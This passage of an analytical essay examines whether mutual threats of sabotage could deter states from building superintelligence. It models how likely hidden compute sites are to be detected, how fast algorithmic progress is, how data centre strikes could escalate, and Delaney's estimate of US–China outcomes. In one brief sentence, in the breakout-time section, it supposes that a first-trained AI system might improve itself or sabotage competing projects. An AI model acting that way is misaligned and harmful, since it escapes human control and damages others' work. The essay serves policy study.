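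The group calculates that a project limited to that 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This is the most encouraging estimate for supporters of an agreement, but it comes from a group that proposes one, and it depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Without an agreement, a rival would have no inspectors and probably incomplete customer records, so the hidden share could easily exceed 1.5%.

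### How long a site could stay hidden

The chance of detection also depends on how long a project has to run. If a rival has a constant 30% chance of finding a hidden site each year, the chance that the site stays hidden for *n* years is 0.7ⁿ, which is 34% for three years and 17% for five.

In the model of cheating, these figures give *d* = 0.66 for a three-year project and *d* = 0.83 for a five-year one. If the other two chances stay at 0.9, the project's own chance of success, *q*, is 0.47 for the shorter project and 0.33 for the longer one. The original threshold for cheating was one in three. The state therefore starts the three-year project but narrowly decides against the five-year one. (This assumes that the rival can still stop a project it finds in the last year, which may be optimistic.)

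A smaller project is harder to find but takes longer to finish. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of finding a small project that needs ten years, the project has a 35% chance of staying hidden until it is finished, almost the same as the larger project has over three years. Hiding fewer chips therefore helps a state only if the yearly chance of detection falls faster than the project's length increases.

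A second, independent signal makes a hidden site much easier to find. If chip records and human sources each have an independent 30% chance of revealing a site in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 51%. The chance that the site stays hidden is then 12% over three years and 3% over five. Some signals are not independent. Satellite images of cooling equipment and records of electricity use both depend on how much power a site consumes, so a site too small to show up in one is probably too small to show up in the other, whereas a whistleblower could expose a site of any size.

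The constant 30% is also a simplification, because some sites are easier to find than others. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 60% chance of detection each year and the other half have none. The average in the first year is still 30%, but the chance that a site stays hidden for three years is 53% instead of 34%. By then, nearly all the sites still hidden are ones the search can't find, so continuing the same search would find very few more.

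### False alarms when the response is an attack

Extending a search to smaller sites means checking many more innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (70% confidence interval) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Suppose one hidden project exists, and a search method has a 90% chance of flagging it but also flags 1% of innocent sites. Searching 1,000 sites produces about ten false alarms, so a flagged site has about an 8% chance of being the hidden project. Searching 20,000 sites produces about 200, and the chance falls below 0.5%.

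A second independent method can correct most of these mistakes. If it is equally accurate and the rival acts only on sites that both methods flag, an alarm is right 89% of the time among 1,000 sites and 29% of the time among 20,000. In the campaign model, the saboteur could cause a five-year delay only if it was at least 70% sure before attacking, so two methods would be enough for the large sites but not the small ones.

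Requiring both methods to agree lowers the chance of flagging the real project from 90% to 81%. A state that acted when either method flagged a site would miss very few projects, but it would roughly double the false alarms.

Attacking the wrong building could start a war, while inspecting it would only waste a day. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that states respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. They could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown, and impose partial penalties if doubts remained. Most of these steps need an agreement or at least some cooperation. A state that relies only on secret intelligence has fewer options between ignoring a warning and acting on it. Asking its rival for an explanation may also reveal its source and give the rival time to move the chips.

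### Finding one site and finding them all

Finding one hidden site can be enough to expose a state that has broken an agreement. If the state has ten hidden sites and its rival has a 30% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 97%. The rival could then impose sanctions or leave the agreement.

Destroying the project is much harder. Even if the rival has an 80% chance of finding each of the ten sites, it has only an 11% chance of finding all of them, and on average it would miss two. It wouldn't know how many it had missed, because it wouldn't know there were ten. Finding the first site might make it less confident, since that would prove the other state was hiding sites.

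Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many sites both missed. If one finds eight sites, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, the second search has found half of the first search's sites. It has therefore probably found about half of all sites, which suggests a total of twelve. The two lists name ten different sites, so about two are still missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations when they can't catch every animal. The estimate is too low if some sites are hard for both searches to find, and a careful state would try to build such sites.

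In a sustained campaign, the attacker has to find new hidden sites every month. The strike model's most severe scenario assumes that the attacker destroys 90% of new compute each month, but a 30% chance of detecting a hidden site over a year is only about 3% over a month. If the defender put a fifth of its new chips into hidden sites and the attacker destroyed 90% of the rest, about 27% of new compute would survive its first month, compared with 10% in the strike model. The attacker would find some of the hidden sites later, but by then their chips would have done months of work.

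Detection might also become harder once the strikes began. The defender would expel inspectors, stop sharing records and guard its staff more closely, and it would have good reason to hide more of its new chips. If it hid half of them and the monthly chance of detection stayed at 3%, more than half of its new compute would survive the first month.

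## Algorithmic progress and the falling need for chips

As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. A hidden site that is too small to build superintelligence today might therefore be large enough in a few years, with the same chips and power use. How long this takes depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and the main published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

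### How researchers measure progress

Most researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. A gain of 3 times a year means that a third of the compute is enough a year later. The gain includes improvements in training data as well as in algorithms.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell about threefold each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and leaves out the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches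 it to reason.

More recent estimates are higher. Anson Ho, the first author of that paper, reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A December 2025 paper he wrote with other colleagues estimated a factor of about 6 a year, ranging from 2 to 50 across families of models. In February 2026 his best guess for all stages of training was a factor of 10 a year, and he gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

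MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year. Its author, Aaron Scher, used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he identified the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell. The median across scores was 16 times a year, and his weighted average was about 60. Individual scores gave rates from 2 to 30,000 times a year, so a few unusual models can change the result a lot. Scher's own estimate is about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

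Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors on the December 2025 paper, thinks this method overstates progress. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. Many also use more compute each time they answer a question, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. But Shah's central guess was still that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13 times in the year to September 2026. Scher's was 20 times, and both figures are well above 3.

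*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives some support to the lower figures. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but much of that comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. After adjusting for hardware, the paper finds that the gain from better algorithms is close to the pre-training rate, a factor of about 3 a year.

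### A site with a thousandth of the compute

Suppose a hidden site has a thousandth of the compute that superintelligence would need with today's methods. If better methods divide the compute needed by *g* each year, the site will have enough after ln(1000)/ln(*g*) years. The table combines that wait with the 30% yearly chance of detection assumed earlier.

| Yearly gain | Years until the site is large enough | Chance that it is still hidden |
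|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 11% |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 25% |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 34% |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 41% |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 55% |

If the rival stops work at every site it finds, the last column is also the project's chance of success. In the earlier model, a state cheats when that chance is above one in three. It therefore holds back if methods improve by a factor of 3 or 6 a year, and starts the hidden project if they improve by a factor of 16 or 60. The break-even factor is about 9.4 a year, just below Ho's best guess, so a government that took the research seriously could decide either to hold back or to start the project.

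The assumption that the rival stops every site it finds favours restraint. If the rival acts on a discovery only 90% of the time and its attacks work 90% of the time, the break-even rate falls to about fourfold a year. The assumed detection rate may also be too high for so small a site. If superintelligence needed a million of today's chips, a site with a thousandth of that number would have 1,000 chips and cooling equipment like a hospital's. With a 10% yearly chance of detection, the site would have a 52% chance of staying hidden until its chips were enough, even if the number needed fell only threefold a year.

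### Matching a known capability and reaching a new one

Scher's figures describe how quickly developers catch up with a capability that others have already reached. These later developers know the capability is possible, may know roughly how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's output, a technique called distillation. Distillation can greatly reduce the training compute needed. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it was trained to imitate, with 3% of the training compute.

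If both states hold back from superintelligence, a hidden project has no superintelligent model to distil. It must build the first one itself, and how long that takes depends on the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier. This rate is harder to measure than the rate of catching up, because it requires an estimate of how well older methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them. It could well be slower too, so the rows for 3, 6 and 10 times a year are the better guide to a hidden project under mutual restraint. The project could still distil any models that existed when the agreement began.

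The faster rates matter more once one state has taken a clear lead. If a state builds a dangerous system and the compute others need to match it falls 60-fold in a year, a country with a sixtieth of the first state's compute could match the system a year later. To keep its advantage, the leading state would have to use it quickly or stop everyone else from catching up.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

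The calculation also assumes that a small site benefits from new methods as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that it benefits less. They trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure how much compute each saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, and they estimate that the rest reduced it by less than another factor of 10. The total reduction between 2012 and 2023 was therefore less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000-fold.

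Most of the difference seems to come from methods that save more compute as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design that language models commonly used before it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to 2023 training runs, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

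A 100-fold gain in eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the hidden site would need 17 years and have a 0.2% chance of staying hidden. This probably understates the hiding state's chances, because a thousandth of a 2023 frontier run is still over a thousand times more compute than the smallest runs the paper considers. The paper's rate for large-scale runs is about 2.1 times a year, which gives a wait of nine years and a 4% chance of staying hidden.

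The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which fits these slower rates. Suppose today's whole stock of chips were just enough for a decisive advantage. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, 1.5% of the stock would be enough in less than four years. It would take more than ten years only if the yearly factor were about 1.5 or less. The group may, however, believe that a decisive advantage needs far more than today's stock.

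Ho takes the evidence on scale seriously but doubts that it explains everything. The experiments were tiny, and the conclusion about frontier models extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better data, which he thinks accounts for a large part of recent progress. AI capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from scale. A small site could benefit from better data even if it had too few chips to get the most from a new design.

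### Research needs chips too

Developers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and finds support for the idea that some advances help only when developers scale them up. A researcher with few chips might test such a method, see no benefit and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, whether from regulation, power shortages or the chip supply. Strikes on data centres would have a similar effect, and this is how the strike model accounts for software progress.

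*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If a hidden site had to do its own research and divided its chips the same way, it would have a ten-thousandth of the compute it needed for training. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, this division adds about two years to the wait and cuts the chance of staying hidden from 11% to 5%.

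A state would therefore prefer to get its ideas from elsewhere. It could read published papers, hire people from commercial laboratories, spy on its rival or order its own companies to share what they know. An agreement that let those companies keep improving ordinary AI products would give the hidden project a steady supply of new methods, so the project could use nearly all its chips for training.

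Secrecy limits that supply. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is specific to particular developers, so methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. It also finds that more compute drives most of the progress at the frontier, while better techniques matter most below it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secrecy could considerably slow developers with little compute, but argues that they will still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops completely. Under an agreement, a delay of a few years could be enough, because each extra year gives the rival another chance to find the site.

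### How much AI research AI now does

The calculation so far treats *g* as constant, but it could rise if AI systems take over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues collect the evidence, most of it from AI companies reporting on their own systems. Anthropic's researchers estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. In April 2026 the same model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of Anthropic's comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

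Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback has become self-sustaining, meaning that better AI would keep speeding up progress even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. This happens if

*r* × *e* × *s* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. *s* is the number of points that developers gain when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. With *r* set at 1 and *s* at 6.5, based on past data, an extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

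To estimate *e*, they assume that Anthropic's researchers got no benefit from AI in February 2025 and that it now makes them four times as productive. Claude gained 16 points over that period, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. The feedback is too weak to sustain itself even with the fourfold figure, which they think is very likely too high. However, they think the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

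This condition fits a hidden project quite well because it concerns progress when chips and staff stay fixed. If a site had to make its own discoveries, its progress would slow over time below the threshold but speed up above it, with no new equipment for a satellite to see.

The estimate is fragile, though, because *r* depends on Ho and colleagues' rate of 3 times a year. If the rate is 10, as Ho now guesses, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%, so the feedback would already be self-sustaining. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, research effort contributed less and the threshold is higher. After weighing both corrections, Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than it seemed before, though still possible.

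A shortage of compute could also stop the feedback at a small site. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only up to a limit set by the developer's training compute. A hidden project would then stall at that limit, however good its automated researchers were. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could cause short spurts of progress. For example, research can at most double the speed of a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity. A spurt might still be enough for a hidden project, which needs a 1,000-fold gain but no further progress after that.

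### What faster progress does to breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state needs to reach a dangerous capability after it decides to abandon restraint. It gets shorter as training methods improve, even if everyone keeps the agreement. Suppose a state's declared data centres would need 24 months to train a dangerous system today. If the computing needed for training fell by a factor of 3 each year, the same data centres would need less than three months two years from now. If it fell by a factor of 10 each year, they would need about a week. Inspectors who took a month to confirm a violation would have plenty of time to warn their government today, but in two years, at the faster rate, the training would be over before they reported it.

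A stronger feedback loop would shorten these times further. If automated research tripled the pace of progress, a year's progress would take four months, and a gain of 3 times a year would become 27 times a year. The hidden site in the example would be large enough after 2.1 years instead of 6.3, and its chance of staying hidden would rise from 11% to 47%. Cheating would then become the better choice for a state that had been right to hold back.

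Forecasters METR consulted in August 2025 thought a speed-up of this size was possible but unlikely. The median forecast that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Those forecasts predate the evidence from 2026. Ho also considers a more extreme case, to which he gives a chance of about 15%, in which automated research improves efficiency 100,000 times in one year. The hidden site would then be ready in about seven months, with an 81% chance of still being undetected.

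The rival's breakout time falls as well. Even if the rival discovers the hidden project late, it may have a thousand times as many chips in its declared data centres, and with the same methods it could train a similar system much faster. That makes a hidden project less attractive if the rival has kept up with the research. The rival's ability to train quickly is less reassuring if the first system trained can improve itself or sabotage its competitors before they catch up. Short breakout times on both sides also leave very little time to check whether an alarm is false.

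### Limits on research

An agreement that limits only chips has to keep lowering its limit as algorithms improve. If an unmonitored cluster of 10,000 chips is safe today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the safe size falls to about 41 chips after five years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it falls to about one. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

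If such restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3, the hidden site would have to wait 6.3 years instead of 3, and its chance of staying hidden that long would fall from 34% to 11%. A state willing to hide chips would presumably ignore the limits on research too. But if other laboratories stopped looking for more efficient methods, or stopped publishing them, the hidden project would have to find them with its own staff and small supply of chips.

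Checking compliance with these limits would be harder than counting chips. Research can take place in an ordinary office, and a researcher can carry the result across a border in her head. The same research may also have a permitted use, since a method that makes a commercial chatbot cheaper to train may also make a dangerous system cheaper to train.

Barnett suggests that governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Classified programmes would also be hard to monitor, because a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its secret laboratories too. Even a state with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none. But relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle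 to recruit many of them without its rivals noticing.

That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett notes that training such a system might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy could take only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then learn little from interviewing human researchers about how fast a state was improving its methods. Barnett therefore argues that preventing anyone from training a model that can automate AI research would cost far less than containing it afterwards. He warns that governments may not be able to tell when they are about to lose that option, and advises them to act soon.

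## Whether a state would carry out the threat

Most of the earlier examples assumed that a state would act 90% of the time once it had found a rival's hidden project. Many critics of MAIM think the real chance is much lower. A government could have good evidence and effective weapons and still decide that attacking a nuclear-armed rival is too dangerous. If the rival expects that decision, it can start its project anyway.

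### What a threat needs in order to deter

In April 2025, David Abecassis applied a checklist from deterrence research to MAIM in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). On his list, a threat deters a rival if

- the rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line;
- the threatening state can monitor the line;
- it can explain clearly where the line is;
- the rival believes it has the means to respond;
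- the rival believes it has the will to respond;
- the response would cost the rival more than it could gain;
- the rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's main problem, but he also doubts that sabotage would set a rival back enough. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but he had yet to see an exercise in which sabotage of any kind, including missile strikes, halted development. The players were willing to sabotage each other but struggled to do enough of it to matter, though a few games are weak evidence of how real governments would act.

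If sabotage only delays a project, a state may have to threaten punishment as well, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis warns that such threats are more likely to escalate. But he thinks a cautious leadership might be easier to deter, because it might refuse to risk a huge investment on a project that would probably fail, even if the prize were large enough to make the risk worthwhile on average.

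### No clear moment to act

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney argue that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A leading state can advance by what strategists call salami-slicing, taking small steps that each seem too minor to justify an attack.

Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival came to dominate it, and the rival gets there in ten equal steps. Responding with a campaign of sabotage would do the state 15 units of harm. Each step does only 10, so a state that judged every step separately would never respond, and would end up suffering all 100.

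Abecassis thinks that a red line at fully automated AI research, as Hendrycks proposes, would make the response about as late as possible. The same systems might write ordinary software one week and design their successors the next. The change could also be gradual, and a rival would have to decide whether to attack when AI made researchers four, ten or a hundred times as productive.

A state could instead draw the line at what a model can do, before anyone uses it for AI research. But a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, so a lot of commercial development would cross the line. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can improve a model considerably after training it, so one that tests below the line might be above it a few months later.

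Delaney's later review of the arguments on both sides includes the reply that a threat can deter without a precise line. NATO countries have not said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. A similar threat could work against salami-slicing. If a state thinks each of ten steps has a 10% chance of provoking sabotage that ends the project, it has only a 35% chance of completing all ten. The state in the original cheating example needed a chance above one in three, so this vague threat would almost be enough to deter it.

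The threat may weaken, though, if the rival doesn't respond to the state's first steps. Suppose the state thinks its rival is equally likely to be bluffing or serious, and that a serious rival would respond to each step 20% of the time. The chance of a response to the first step is again 10%. After five steps without a response, the state should put the chance that its rival is serious at about 25%, and the chance of a response to the next step at about 5%. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so American leaders might assume it was bluffing again.

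Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. These are easier to monitor, and an early line leaves more time to respond, though it would delay some of AI's benefits. But as with any early strike, a state enforcing this line would be acting on weak evidence of danger. Abecassis himself asks why governments haven't already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

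Inspections would help a state judge when its rival had crossed a line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat has to refer to something the state can observe, and the state needs the inspections to observe it. A state could instead threaten other assets until its rival admitted inspectors, but he thinks this would be unprecedented and that the rival would have good reason to resist the blackmail.

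### Mistakes about the rival's progress

Since intelligence on AI projects is unreliable, a state might attack a project that posed no danger. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticise MAIM partly on these grounds in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that because nobody could tell when a rival's project had become critical, each side would watch the other obsessively and be prone to misread what it saw, and they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

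A rumour could set off a crisis. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that if a government believes its rival is months from a breakthrough, it may act before any breakthrough has occurred. A government could also misjudge its own position. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

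Uncertainty can also lead governments to do nothing. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. This would make preventive war less likely, but it would also mean that no government would carry out MAIM's threat.

Mazarr offers a more optimistic reason why a state might not carry out the threat. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances that reach different fields at different times, so no single moment would leave a rival facing total defeat. He also sees little sign that the American or Chinese government expects such a moment. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

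If Mazarr is right, states have less reason to attack, and MAIM mostly addresses a problem they won't face. His argument depends on the intelligence recursion being slow or uneven. If it is fast, a government that saw little reason to attack might not notice the danger until it was too late to do much.

In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discusses RAND research on preventive attack and describes a dilemma for government advisers. Keeping leaders ignorant of how powerful AI might become seems irresponsible, but leaders who believe AI could become that powerful may be more willing to go to war over it. MAIM has the same difficulty, because its threat is believable only if leaders take superintelligence seriously, and leaders who do are also more likely to overreact to a false alarm.

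### Retaliation and escalation

A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred if its target threatens to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering shutting down American data centres with a cyberattack would have to weigh that risk, and a missile strike would be more dangerous still. It might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

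An attack could escalate by accident. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem to have long-range missiles it could use for a conventional strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. AI data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one project could look like the start of a general war.

Delaney argues that a state would probably escalate gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. These would show the other side how seriously the state took the matter and leave time to negotiate. They would also help clarify the red line, because the target would learn where it was by provoking a mild response. But mild attacks cause only short delays and prompt the target to improve its defences. The attacker might then have to choose between giving up and moving quickly to much more dangerous methods.

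Whether leaders would take that risk depends on how bad they think domination would be compared with nuclear war. Suppose a government expects its rival to dominate it unless it acts, and considers nuclear war ten times as bad as domination. If sabotage were certain to prevent domination, the government would accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war. If sabotage had only a 40% chance of preventing it, the limit would be 4%. A government that thought nuclear war only twice as bad as domination would accept up to 50% and 20% in the same two cases.

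Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The risk would be greatest if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because so many advanced chips are made there.

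Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to explain why officials might accept a high risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The same attitude would make a threat of sabotage more believable, since a government that would rather risk annihilation than lose might well attack. But a target with that attitude would be harder to deter, and might keep developing AI even while under attack.

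RAND's work on preventive attack gives less support to MAIM. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can at least match humans. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examined three scenarios. It found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

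MAIM relies on attacks to prevent a monopoly, which the study considers less likely than attacks by a state that has one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly already knows the technology works and may have better weapons because of it. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast. Covert sabotage could still be common even if war was unlikely, but it probably wouldn't be enough to stop a determined rival.

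States can also make an attack less likely by giving their rivals less to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could do this. If rivals expected any American advantage to be temporary, the United States might only need to make them somewhat more confident that it would not use that advantage to dominate them. Delaney thinks it would be hard to make a promise that still held once nobody could enforce it. He says the United States could build the promise into American AI systems, so that they would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, but he doubts it would want to restrict itself that much.

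Norms could change too. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would need nearly the reverse of today's norms, under which building a data centre is normal and bombing one in peacetime is not. But Delaney also argues that strategic ideas can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. The attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia in 2026 showed that states will hit them in wartime. A war over Taiwan could make attacks on American data centres seem less extreme.

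### Whether the target would stop

Even a successful attack might not persuade the target to give up. But Delaney thinks the United States would have good reasons to back down if China sabotaged its AI projects. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and a settlement in which both countries remained great powers would meet most American aims. China would probably have to limit its own AI development as well, because the United States would be much more likely to escalate if China attacked American projects while it kept building its own.

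Domestic politics could prevent a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to describe any concession as weakness or surrender to blackmail. Delaney suggests a president could avoid some of this criticism by presenting a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns. That would be easier after covert sabotage, which the public might never hear about, than after a missile strike.

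The target might also hope to build superintelligence before the attacks took effect. Mazarr argues that the first state to do so could prevent its rival from attacking at all. A threat of sabotage might then lead a state that was already close to superintelligence to speed up instead of stopping, particularly if it expected a weaker negotiating position later.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the debate into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

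A reader who commented on the essay was more confident about all three steps, but distinguished mild sabotage from direct strikes. The table compares the reader's estimates with slightly altered versions of Delaney's.

| Estimate | China fears losing its power | China acts | The United States backs down | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Each step 10 points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |
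| Each step 10 points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Reader, mild sabotage | 90% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Reader, direct strikes | 90% | 20% | 70% | 13% |

(The reader's own figure for direct strikes is 17%, but the three numbers multiply to 13%.)

Few people could defend their estimate of any one step to within 10 percentage points, yet changes of that size move the result from 15% to 39%. The largest disagreement is about what counts as acting. The reader thinks China would almost certainly use cyberattacks, which it already does, and would rarely go further. On that view, the two countries could spend a few years quietly sabotaging each other while both kept making progress.

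Another reader thought 70% was far too high for the first step. The reader argued that China's leaders are older party officials who may find the idea of superintelligence outlandish, and that Chinese technology companies can always assure them that the gap is small.

Delaney describes the steps as largely independent. He doesn't need that assumption if each figure is conditional on the steps before it, because the product is then correct however closely the steps are linked. But the product can be wrong if people estimate each step separately and then multiply. Suppose there is an even chance that AI's military power becomes obvious. If it does, the chances of the three steps are 90%, 80% and 80%, and if it doesn't, they are 50%, 40% and 40%. These average to Delaney's figures, but the chance of all three steps rises to 33%.

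The link can also work the other way. If AI's power became obvious, the United States might be more determined to keep building. Suppose it would back down 40% of the time in that case and 80% otherwise. The averages are again the same, but the chance of all three falls to 22%.

The steps also affect each other, because each government acts on what it expects the other to do. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States would escalate. If American resolve lowered the chance of backing down from 60% to 40% and nothing else changed, the result would fall from 25% to 17%. If China expected this and its chance of acting also fell to 40%, the result would be 11%.

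The 25% estimate doesn't quite measure whether deterrence works. It could be too low, because if the threat kept the United States from ever trying to build superintelligence alone, China would have no need to attack, and the second step would not happen even though MAIM had succeeded. However, the estimate counts a delay of only six months as success, while the campaign in the earlier example needed a delay of 2.5 years to be worthwhile.

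Delaney's first two figures can also be used in the model of cheating. Together they give a 42% chance that China becomes afraid and acts effectively. Even if every six-month delay counted as stopping the project for good, the project would have a 58% chance of success, so a state with a threshold of one in three would go ahead. If the penalty for getting caught were 60 instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 60%, and the state would narrowly decide against it.

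### Promises to retaliate for sabotage

Some American specialists want their government to deter attacks on AI projects. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts what would do most to protect AI systems. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states ranked first for importance, though it was not among the ten most cost-effective measures. The July 2026 agenda calls this an "AI deterrence strategy", but it would deter states from attacking AI projects, whereas MAIM is meant to deter states from building them.

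The government would commit in advance to responding, for example with economic sanctions or diplomatic penalties, if a state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. A classified policy would guide officials, and a less specific public statement would warn other countries. Private companies own most of the leading systems, and the government has not said what it would do if a foreign state attacked those systems. Gekker and colleagues think rivals may conclude that they would face few consequences for an attack.

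A believable promise of this kind adds to *K*, the cost of starting a campaign of sabotage. In the earlier example, with a yearly cost of 4, a campaign that delayed a project by three years was worth 3 to the saboteur. A 10% chance of retaliation that cost the saboteur 30 would cancel that gain. A five-year delay was worth 15, so the chance of the same retaliation would have to reach 50%. Sanctions might therefore be enough to discourage real attacks, which would probably cause short delays, without any threat of military force.

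The promise to retaliate protects a hidden project as well as an ordinary business, because a rival that feared retaliation would be less likely to attack either. If both governments made such promises, each would have less reason to think sabotage would stop its own project, and would be less confident that it could stop the other's. Either might then start building because it feared the other would.

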